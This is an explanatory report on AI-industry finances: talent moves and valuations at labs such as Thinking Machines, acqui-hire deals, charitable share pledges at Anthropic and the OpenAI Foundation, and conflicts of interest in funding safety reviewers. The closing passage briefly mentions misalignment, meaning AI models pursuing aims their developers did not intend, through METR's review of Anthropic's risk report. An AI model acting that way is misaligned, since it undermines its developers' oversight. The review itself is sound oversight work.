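In January 2026, three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had joined Meta a few months earlier, and at least two more researchers were leaving the same week. Kahn and Goldman (2026) consider several explanations for the departures in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

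A new lab can offer its founding team shares that may eventually be worth billions, but it can't match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI offer. Its shares are also harder to sell. Google and Meta sometimes let researchers turn stock into cash within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were then discussing going public within a year or two. The large companies also have far more computing power, because they buy so many chips that Nvidia serves them first. Thinking Machines had only one product at the time, a tool for adapting other developers' models, which may have frustrated people used to frequent launches.

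A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". That is one anonymous person's opinion, but Metz's next move is consistent with it. In August he went to Meta, as MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported. Meta was his third employer of the year.

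OpenAI had worked with these researchers for years and knew how good they were, so its eagerness to have them back is good evidence that their skills are real and scarce. The same former researcher suggested that OpenAI also wanted to spoil Thinking Machines' fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. If so, OpenAI was paying partly for the signal their departure sent to investors, as well as for their skills.

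The effect on the company's valuation is harder to interpret. In late 2025 Thinking Machines was discussing a round at a valuation of $50 billion, but the talks broke down, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that by November 2026 a third of the team had left and the company was raising money at $40 billion. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion. The departures may have left Thinking Machines worth much less than it would otherwise have been, but nobody ever invested at the $50 billion valuation, so it is a weak baseline for estimating the loss.

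Investors were probably not paying only for the original team, since they offered $40 billion after so many of its members had left. Murati was still there, and by then investors could also judge the company's first model, Inkling, released in July 2026. Inkling is very large, with 975 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone can download it. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, noted that the company admits it isn't the best model available. The remaining staff could clearly build a large model, though not yet one that leads the field.

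Nvidia's role makes the price harder to interpret. Nvidia was due to supply about half of Thinking Machines' round of $5 billion to $6 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Nvidia's chips, so some of that money will probably return to Nvidia as sales. In July 2026 Nvidia also took a substantial stake in SSI, which expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia invested after a detailed look at SSI's secret research, so its decision is better evidence of skill than SSI's earlier rounds. But SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, so Nvidia also had good reason to invest to win a famous customer.

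### Hiring the founders without buying the company

Sometimes a large firm wants to hire a start-up's staff without buying the company. Suppose investors have put $400 million into an AI company that has few customers. A large firm hires the founders and most of the researchers, and pays the company $450 million for a licence to use its technology. The company passes the money on to its shareholders, so the investors get back slightly more than they put in. The remaining staff work for a company that has lost its founders and whose technology a much bigger rival can also use.

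Such deals are faster than takeovers and may avoid a merger review, although regulators have begun to look at them. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

| Start-up | Large firm | Date | Where the main founders had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | Google DeepMind |
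| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | OpenAI and Google |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | Google |
| Covariant | Amazon | August 2024 | OpenAI and Berkeley |
| Windsurf | Google | July 2025 | Various |

Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million in the Inflection deal, and Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal and $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive almost immediately.

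These deals support the idea that AI companies compete for scarce people. Amazon could see what Adept's and Covariant's founders had done since leaving OpenAI, so it had little need to rely on their old employer's name. But a founder whom Amazon badly wants as a researcher can still be a poor bet to build a company. Venture investors valued Adept at more than $1 billion because they expected it to become a large business, which it never did.

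Adept and Covariant also show how loosely people use the term "OpenAI spin-off". Luan worked at Google between leaving OpenAI and starting Adept, and two of his co-founders had co-written Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Abbeel was a professor at Berkeley, and Chen and Duan were his doctoral students there before all three worked at OpenAI, so they might well have founded a robotics company together without OpenAI.

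Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2025. When Ilya Sutskever refused, Meta recruited his co-founder Daniel Gross. SSI continued under Sutskever and Daniel Levy, and its investors received no compensation for Gross's departure.

### What a study of job moves found

There are few famous founders, so statistical studies have to look at more ordinary employees. Li and colleagues, who used matching to follow firms that became more central in the market for AI staff, drew on about 535 million employment records from online professional profiles. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, then counted how many people in AI jobs moved between each pair of firms every year from 2010 to 2022.

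They measured each firm's position with PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A firm scores highly if it attracts people from firms that themselves score highly:

firm's score = 0.15 / number of firms + 0.85 × sum of (score of each firm it hires from × share of that firm's leavers it receives)

If a firm with a score of 0.04 loses 100 AI workers and 25 of them go to a competitor, the competitor's score rises by 0.85 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.0085. Hiring 25 people from an obscure firm would add far less.

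AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of hiring firms took 56% of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the leading firms changed often. In the United States, 73% of the most central firms in AI hiring were still in that group a year later, compared with 91% for other kinds of work.

Central firms also became more valuable. A one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly, the value of its shares plus its debts) the following year, after adjusting for workforce size and assets. Firms that rose sharply in the ranking were worth about 10% more than matched firms in the following years, though the data are consistent with anything from about 1% to 21%. Revenue rose too, but the evidence for higher earnings was weak.

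Li and colleagues do not conclude that the recruits caused the gains. Engineers may move to firms they expect to do well, or a new strategy could change both a firm's hiring and its value. Investors might also treat impressive hires as a good sign, which would explain why valuations responded more clearly than earnings. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers suggest tracing workers' earlier experience to their new employers' patents and products.

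The study covers only listed firms, so it leaves out OpenAI and every company its former staff founded. Its coverage also ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It supports the general idea that investors value firms that attract people from leading AI employers, but it cannot show how much they value experience at OpenAI.

### Former staff who became investors

Some former OpenAI staff now invest for a living, mostly with other people's money. Peter Deng, OpenAI's former head of consumer products, is a general partner at the venture firm Felicis. Aliisa Rosenthal, OpenAI's first sales leader, joined Acrew Capital in January 2026. Their firms hired them for their judgement and contacts, much as Sequoia hired Roelof Botha from PayPal. The amount these firms have to invest does not depend on the value of OpenAI's shares.

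Leopold Aschenbrenner raised his own fund. He worked at FTX's Future Fund until it collapsed, then on AI safety at OpenAI for about a year, until April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI would match human researchers within a few years, and he gave his investment firm the same name. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Daniel Gross, then still at SSI. By the summer of 2025 the firm managed more than $1.5 billion.

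Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had been at OpenAI too briefly to earn a fortune in shares, so nearly all the money his firm manages came from other people. His time there probably helped persuade them that he knew what he was talking about, but so did the essay he wrote after leaving, which thousands of people read. His firm is mainly a hedge fund that trades shares in listed companies, such as those that supply chips and electricity for AI, so it has less effect on which start-ups get funding than its size suggests.

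Personal wealth matters most in angel investing. OpenAI's share sales of October 2025 and August 2026 paid current and former staff about $13.6 billion before tax. If they put 5% of that into start-ups, they would invest $680 million. That is about a seventh of the round Thinking Machines is now raising, but it would fund 6,800 investments of $100,000 each. Their angel investments are therefore unlikely to determine which lab can afford to train a leading model, but could help thousands of small companies hire their first engineers.

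Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true percentage. When a US start-up reports a private share sale to the regulator, it discloses the amount and names its executives and directors, but not the investors. Angel investors become publicly known mainly when they or the founders announce a deal, which they are more likely to do when the company is doing well.

### Whether former colleagues fund one another

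Rosenthal has said she plans to look for deals among founders who used to work at OpenAI, and *The OpenAI mafia* says that Deng already does. Felicis backed Periodic Labs early, and Deng and Fedus had worked at OpenAI at the same time. Their acquaintance may have helped Felicis invest early, but Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia also invested, so Periodic would almost certainly have raised the money without Felicis.

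These are anecdotes, and no published count compares how often investors back former colleagues with how often they back similar strangers. Such a count would need a carefully chosen comparison group. In a hypothetical example, investors who used to work at OpenAI make 200 investments in AI start-ups, 30 of them in companies run by founders who also came from OpenAI. If such founders run 5% of all AI start-ups, one would expect 10 such investments, so the investors seem to favour their former colleagues, backing them three times as often as expected.

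But these investors mostly live in San Francisco and specialise in advanced research companies, where founders from OpenAI are common. If similar investors who never worked at OpenAI made 12% of their deals with companies that have founders from OpenAI, the expected number would be 24 rather than 10, leaving only 6 of the 30 deals to explain.

Those 6 might still reflect a shared specialism too narrow to show up in the data. Knowing which investors and founders worked at OpenAI at the same time would help separate the effect of personal contact from that of trust in the OpenAI name.

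## Shares set aside for giving at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, its founders and staff, and the OpenAI Foundation have set aside or promised shares that were worth about $616 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Americans gave almost exactly that much to charity in 2025. Very little of this money has reached a working charity yet. The shares fall into four pools, and different people control each one.

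| Pool | Who decides how to spend it | When most of it can move | Value on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | The foundation's directors | Now, through private sales, but more easily once OpenAI lists | $325 billion |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Each of the seven co-founders | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 | $131 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | No timetable yet | $82 billion |
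| Anthropic staff pledges and the company match | Each employee, usually through a donor-advised fund | By 17 May 2027 | $78 billion |

The Anthropic figures use the company's first-day closing price of $97.17. The shares fell to $87.64 two sessions later. They reached a record $124.17 on 4 December, then dropped to $114.44 the same morning, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). They closed at $115.68 on 7 December and traded at $117.05 around midday on the 8th, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026). The three Anthropic pools contain about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion. They were worth $291 billion at the first-day close and $347 billion at the 7 December close.

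### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and gave it 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company as of June. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* that Anthropic considers the fund roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation. But the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, while Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns and controls. Anthropic's board could therefore slow or redirect the fund's giving, unless the company adopts rules to prevent this. Anthropic has promised to publish more in the coming months about how it will govern the fund.

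Anthropic's founders will probably have the most say in how the company is run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

The fund has no say in running Anthropic because its shares are non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic states in its listing documents that these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Some charities that own Anthropic shares do not vote them either. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

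Anthropic's board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price of $83, which puts the next addition at about $124.50 a share. The record price on 4 December was 33 cents short of that. Anthropic has not yet explained whether briefly reaching the price would be enough. It also hasn't explained whether the following addition would come at $166 (100% above the baseline) or $186.75 (50% above $124.50).

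This rule makes the fund's value rise faster than the share price. At $83, its 846.8 million shares were worth $70 billion. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added 2%, the fund would own about 1.19 billion shares worth $148 billion, more than double its earlier value. The addition would leave each of the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

Anthropic has not said when the fund will start making grants. It has separately promised smaller sums: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It put the Bay Area money into a donor-advised fund, which has so far paid out $500,000 to a food bank and three other local causes. The three promises total 0.4% of the value of the Public Benefit Fund's shares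 on 7 December.

### The staff match

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity. For staff who joined by 2024, it adds three shares for each one pledged, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it adds one share for each one pledged, on up to a quarter of their stock.

Take two employees with $10 million of stock each, one hired in 2023 and the other in 2026. If both pledge as much as the company will match, the gifts look like this:

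| | Hired in 2023 | Hired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's pledge | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Company match | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Total for charity | $20 million | $5 million |
| Cost to the employee of each dollar for charity | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| Cost of each further dollar, above the cap | $1 | $1 |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation match. TechCrunch estimated that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching stock at $95 a share. If every pledge qualifies, about $15 billion must come from earlier hires, whose gifts are matched 3-to-1, and $8 billion from people on 1-to-1 terms, since 3 × 15 + 8 = 53. On that basis, the earlier hires account for about two-thirds of the pledged stock, though they are a minority of today's 5,300 employees.

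Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares rather than cash, but the match still has a cost. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that it appeared as a large non-cash expense in the figures the company showed to prospective investors. TechCrunch estimates the match at about 560 million shares, or 3% of the company. Adding the Public Benefit Fund's shares brings the total to nearly 8%.

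The lockup on staff shares ends by 17 May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. The shares will then usually go into donor-advised funds, so charities may wait much longer for the money. Anthropic works with fund sponsors such as Daffy, whose chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that he expects these younger donors to give quickly. Daffy would gain from their business, and Nash gave no figures to support this expectation.

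### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. The Associated Press valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price. At the 7 December close they were worth $156 billion, and the founders would keep shares worth about $39 billion in total.

Dario Amodei gave his reasons in a letter published earlier in 2026 and quoted in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). He fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", thinks wealthy people have an obligation to help prevent it, and regrets that many in the technology industry have become cynical about philanthropy.

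The Anthropic founders' pledges to donate are not legally enforceable. In its listing documents, Anthropic describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Such a programme is not usually associated with effective altruism, so the founders may give to a wider range of causes than their reputation suggests.

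Some of the founders' shares can leave the lockup after about 180 days, and the rest by 18 November 2027 or soon after the company's results for the third quarter of that year. A founder could not finish giving away the full 80% before late 2027.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly 26% of OpenAI, though later share issues will have reduced the percentage slightly. At the $1.25 trillion valuation investors reportedly accepted in November 2026, a 26% stake is worth $325 billion, about four times the value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive extra shares, which pays off if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

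Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation can sell shares privately to pay for grants, but large sales will be easier once OpenAI goes public. Its assets already belong to a charity and have to serve that charity's purposes, whereas a founder can withdraw a pledge.

In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health research and protecting society against the risks of AI. That December it announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits. It then pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, as Rob Reich recalled in the Asterisk debate. That is 0.3% of the foundation's present assets.

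US law would require the foundation to spend far more if it had a different legal status. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving pointed out that it is still a public charity, a category with no minimum payout. He suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or $16 billion at today's valuation. Its directors have another reason to avoid that change, since US law generally stops private foundations and their insiders from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting shares.

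Reich also noted that the foundation could legally meet its $1 billion pledge by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, where it would count as given before any working charity received it. Berger doubted that it could. The foundation's published grants for 2026 will show whether it did.

### Redoing the $37 billion estimate

Much of the excitement about this money began with Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay by the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that AI wealth would add at least $37 billion a year to what donors want to spend. Her calculation has three parts:

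- OpenAI Foundation: 26% × $850 billion ≈ $220 billion
- Anthropic's founders: 13% × $900 billion × 80% ≈ $90 billion
- Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion

The employee figure is the roughest. Ransohoff based it on someone else's estimate that staff held $20 billion to $40 billion in donor-advised funds when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate to a $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and Ransohoff chose a number near the bottom of that range.

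The three parts total $370 billion, and she assumed that donors would like to spend 10% of it a year. She considered this conservative because foundations pay out 5–9% on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. If both companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15%, they would want to spend around $100 billion a year.

Both companies have since become much more valuable. Some of her assumptions also need correcting. The Associated Press figure for the founders' pledges implies that they own about 9% of Anthropic, not 13%, and the Public Benefit Fund did not exist when she wrote. With values from Anthropic's first day of trading, her method gives these results:

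| Pool | Value | Yearly spending at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $325 billion | $16 billion | $33 billion | $65 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $131 billion | $7 billion | $13 billion | $26 billion |
| Staff pledges and match | $78 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| Ransohoff's three pools | $534 billion | $27 billion | $53 billion | $107 billion |
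| Public Benefit Fund | $82 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| All four pools | $616 billion | $31 billion | $62 billion | $123 billion |

The choice of payout rate affects the estimate of annual giving more than the rise in share prices since May does. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% quadruples the estimate, while six months of gains raised the value of her three pools by 44%. In July, Berger thought $40 billion a year was a reasonable rough estimate, but he warned that the range of possible outcomes is very wide because they depend on two volatile companies and on donors who have never given on this scale.

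### A rate on wealth and a rate on charitable assets

Nick Allardice, who works at the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, doubts that donations will reach $50 billion a year, because the very rich give only about 1.2% of their assets a year. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a guide for charities from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, agrees. Using 1.2% instead of 10% in Ransohoff's calculation would reduce her figure from $37 billion to $4.4 billion.

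But Allardice's 1.2%, like Reich's similar figure, is a share of everything that rich people own, and Ransohoff's 10% is a share of what they have already set aside for charity. For any one donor:

spending as a share of wealth = share of wealth set aside × payout rate

Suppose a woman with $1 billion puts $120 million in a donor-advised fund and recommends grants of $12 million a year. Her payout rate is 10%, and her yearly grants are 1.2% of her wealth. Allardice and Ransohoff could both be describing her accurately. Applying the 1.2% to the $120 million in her fund would predict yearly grants of $1.4 million, less than an eighth of the actual amount.

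Adding the two rates together could also count the same gift twice. Statistics on how much rich people give often include a gift to a donor-advised fund in the year the donor makes it, and payout rates include the same money when it leaves the fund.

A payout rate makes sense for the OpenAI Foundation's shares and the staff's pledged shares, because they are charitable assets or soon will be. The founders' shares are still personal wealth, so the lower rate of 1.2% is the better guide until the founders give them away. Their stake in Anthropic was worth $164 billion on the first day of trading, which at that rate implies giving of about $2 billion a year. Neither rate fits the Public Benefit Fund well, because it belongs to a company that can spend as much or as little as it likes.

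| Pool | Cautious assumption | Yearly spending | Middle assumption | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Stays at its 2026 pledge | $1 billion | Pays out 5% | $16 billion |
| Founders | Give 1.2% of their Anthropic shares | $2 billion | The same | $2 billion |
| Staff pledges and match | Pay out 5% | $4 billion | Pay out 20% | $16 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | Makes no grants | $0 | Pays out 5% | $4 billion |
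| Total | | $7 billion | | $38 billion |

The middle total is almost the same as Ransohoff's $37 billion, but this is a coincidence, because it combines larger pools with lower rates for most of them. It also assumes that the founders will give no faster than other very rich people, despite their pledges. If they gave away the full $131 billion evenly over 20 years, they would add $6.6 billion a year rather than $2 billion. The cautious column looks more realistic for 2027, because the lockups last for much of the year and the fund has no timetable. The middle column might be realistic by the end of the decade if share prices hold.

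### Objections to the forecast, and Berger's reply

Reich expects many AI donors to leave money idle in donor-advised funds, and says wealth advisers are already urging Anthropic staff to do so. He is nearly as critical of private foundations that spend only the required minimum and plan to exist forever.

Berger agreed that the risk is real but isn't very worried about it. Donor-advised funds in the United States hold roughly $300 billion in total, only about half a year of American giving, and he thinks the average fund pays out quickly. He is more troubled by the tax rules for gifts of shares. Because the gift is deductible and the gain is untaxed, the government in effect adds almost $2 for every $1 that a donor in the top tax bracket gives up, while someone who doesn't itemise deductions gets nothing.

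Those tax rules and the match reinforce each other. With a subsidy of nearly 2 to 1, giving away $1 of shares costs the donor a little over 33 cents. If Anthropic adds $3, the charity receives $4, so each charitable dollar costs the employee less than 9 cents. Few donors have had such an incentive to put shares into a charitable account. But employees receive both benefits when they make the gift, and neither encourages them to recommend grants quickly afterwards. Reich's worry therefore applies especially to Anthropic's staff, even if Berger is right about the average fund. Knowing who is right will take several years of payout figures from these donors.

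Geneva Global is sceptical because it expects donors to behave much as they always have. It sees AI wealth as the latest of several supposed revolutions in giving, after the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and the novelist MacKenzie Scott's large gifts. It cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who found that almost no major billionaires besides Scott and the duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney have consistently spent 10% or more of their fortunes a year. This is strong evidence about the founders but weaker evidence about the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors are not giving away their own money.

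Some effective altruists worry that charities will repeat the mistake they made with FTX by making large plans for money that exists only on paper. These effective altruists recommend reversible steps, such as planning a bigger programme without yet hiring for it. Geneva Global similarly advises charities not to neglect their other donors while pursuing AI millionaires, since the millionaires may take 18 months to decline.

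Ransohoff thinks American charities could absorb another $50 billion a year, since they already handle around $600 billion, but she is less sure that there are $50 billion worth of projects that these donors would find compelling. She calculates that $50 billion a year could pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. GiveDirectly, which sends money straight to poor households and can grow faster than most charities, estimates that it could use about $1 billion over the next year.

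Berger is also less worried that donors will have nothing to spend the money on. He says the sum equals about five Gates Foundations, which is very large, but donors have built one before. He adds that the United States cut foreign aid by roughly $40 billion a year in 2025, so donors who could think of nothing better could replace that funding. The new donors may not want to spend the money on foreign aid, though, and Berger expects them to direct well under half of it on the advice of organisations like his.

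### How much of the giving Anthropic caused

Anthropic clearly caused part of this giving. The matching shares and the Public Benefit Fund were together worth about $136 billion on the first day of trading, and they came from Anthropic's shareholders rather than its staff. Amazon, Google and the other investors are very unlikely to have given 8% of their holdings to charity unprompted. This money counts as the company's influence even if every employee was already generous before joining, because no employee could have given it alone.

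It is harder to say how much Anthropic affected what its staff personally give. The founders were interested in charity before they started the company. Pollard recounts that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, as doctoral students sharing a car to an event, spent the ride discussing how to find the charitable causes that do the most good. Kaplan told this story in 2025, when he had an incentive to recall it, but other evidence also suggests that the interest came first. Some staff had signed dated pledges to give at least a tenth of their income before they joined. For these people, Anthropic's main effect was to greatly increase how much money they had to give.

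Anthropic also tries to select people who care about more than money. In 2026 it reportedly began asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted online that they had said they would not be happy. The question is a weak test of anyone who has prepared for it, and Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. It is better evidence of what concerns the company's leaders. Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money makes it harder to keep staff who are committed to the mission, which suggests he thinks recent applicants differ from earlier ones. If he is right, how much the first few hundred employees gave is a poor guide to how much the next few thousand will give.

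Half the staff take part in the match, but this alone is weak evidence that they care strongly about charity or that the match increased giving. The match is so generous that many people with only a mild interest in charity might join, and people with a strong interest might have given the same shares without it.

### Comparing people hired before and after the change

The match's cut-off date creates something close to a natural experiment. If people hired just before the date give much more than those hired just after, the match probably caused the difference.

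Anthropic changed the cap and the matching ratio at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose that of ten people hired just before the cut-off, four pledge nothing, two pledge 10% of their stock and four pledge 50%, an average of 22%. The ten people hired just afterwards are equally generous and the lower ratio discourages none of them, but nobody pledges more than the company will match. Four pledge nothing, two pledge 10% and four pledge 25%, an average of 12%. A researcher might attribute the 10-point drop to the lower ratio, although the cap caused all of it.

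Counting how many people pledge anything would help, because a 25% cap does not stop anyone from pledging 10%. In the example, six out of ten people in each group pledge, which correctly shows that the ratio made no difference. However, this count would miss people who kept giving but gave less.

A smaller company match could lead some people to pledge more. An employee who wants a charity to receive $4 million needs to pledge $1 million if the company adds three times as much, but $2 million if it adds an equal amount. Researchers would have to measure separately what employees give up and what charities receive, because one could rise while the other falls.

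Earlier hires are also richer. Suppose Anthropic promised two engineers $300,000 of stock each, one when the shares cost $10 and the other after a funding round had raised the price to $30. The first received 30,000 shares, worth $3.5 million at the 7 December close, and the second received 10,000, worth $1.2 million. Measuring pledges as a percentage of each person's stock only partly corrects for this, because someone with $3.5 million can spare half of it more easily than someone with $1.2 million can. Even people hired weeks apart can differ this much if a funding round fell in those weeks.

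The match may also have affected who joined. People who planned to give a lot had more reason to join while the terms were generous, and anyone who knew the terms were about to change could have hurried to start in time. The earlier group would then contain keener donors, which would partly explain their larger gifts. Researchers could check this by comparing the proportion of each group that had signed a giving pledge or made large donations before applying. If the proportions were similar, the match would be the more likely explanation for any gap in giving.

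Even a reliable result would only measure how giving differs between a very generous match and a fairly generous one. To estimate what the same people would have given without a match, a researcher would have to compare them with similar engineers at a company that doesn't offer one. Those engineers did not choose to work at Anthropic, so they may also differ in how much they would give.

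## Gifts from AI company staff to safety organisations and political campaigns

An Anthropic employee who donates to a group that reviews Anthropic's safety claims, or to a candidate who wants to regulate AI, could affect the value of her own shares. She has no financial interest in the result when she donates to buy malaria nets.

The concern about gifts to safety groups depends on four claims all being true: staff own shares that could lose value if a respected group judged their company unsafe; they give money to groups that make such judgements; the groups come to depend on that money; and this dependence makes them judge the company less harshly.

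### The motive to protect the shares

The first step is partly true. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of stock and gives $100,000 to a group that reviews her employer. If the group publishes a harsh report and the share price falls 3%, her stock loses $150,000 in value, more than she gave.

It is less clear that such reports affect a company's share price. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published two partly critical reviews of Anthropic in the month before the company listed. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range at which the banks had marketed the offering, according to Canelakes. They might have paid more without the reviews.

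We also cannot infer what donors want from the shares they own. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because AI worried them, and they may prefer a tough reviewer. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, funds efforts to restrain the industry. But he was already rich from Skype, and an engineer whose whole fortune is in Anthropic stock may feel differently. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

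### Karnofsky's remark about reviewers

The second step is mostly a forecast, and one of the people who made it, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic. He stepped back from running Open Philanthropy in 2023 and joined Anthropic in early 2025. He led the work on the new version of the company's safety framework, which it announced in February 2026. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

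The framework recommends that leading AI companies commission outside bodies to review their safety claims, and it requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community. He added that these employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing, Transformer reported. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still get much of its budget from Anthropic shareholders.

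Karnofsky spent years deciding which AI safety groups to fund, and then helped decide how outsiders should check Anthropic. His background gives the company unusually good contacts among its possible reviewers. His belief in working closely with AI companies probably did not come from Anthropic, since Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed.

Other staff have similar ties. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Nobody has published a total for staff donations to safety groups, and donor-advised funds will hide much of this giving.

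### Which groups take the money

Whether a group comes to depend on AI company staff is partly its own choice.

| Organisation | What it does | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models and reviews companies' risk reports | Refuses both, but uses free access to companies' models |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress and builds tests of ability | Accepts money from AI companies |
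| Center for AI Safety | Researches AI risks and promotes public awareness of them | No published policy on staff gifts in March 2026 |
| FAR AI | Does technical safety research | No published policy on staff gifts in March 2026 |
| MIRI | Argues for an international halt to work on superintelligence | No published policy on staff gifts in March 2026 |

METR has tightened its donation rules as AI company staff have grown richer. Its founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual staff if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it was usually stricter in practice. By November it had stopped accepting donations made or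 directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

Epoch AI does paid work for the companies whose progress it measures. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot of a new test for Anthropic in 2024. Epoch does not lobby or take positions on AI policy, but its test results can still matter to a customer.

METR's ban leaves some financial links with Anthropic in place. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and donors who follow the recommendations of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021. If they still hold their shares, METR receives money from people who gain when Anthropic does well, though neither works there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules, which METR follows, partly because they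 let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

METR also accepts money from pooled funds, which collect from many donors and decide which groups receive grants. Pooling makes it harder for a donor to punish a group for a bad review. If an engineer gives $100,000 to a fund that supports 30 groups, she cannot withdraw her support from one without withdrawing it from the other 29.

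### What METR said about Anthropic

METR refuses gifts from the staff of companies it reviews, and its reviews show how such a group behaves. In August 2026 Anthropic claimed in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards had made them safe.

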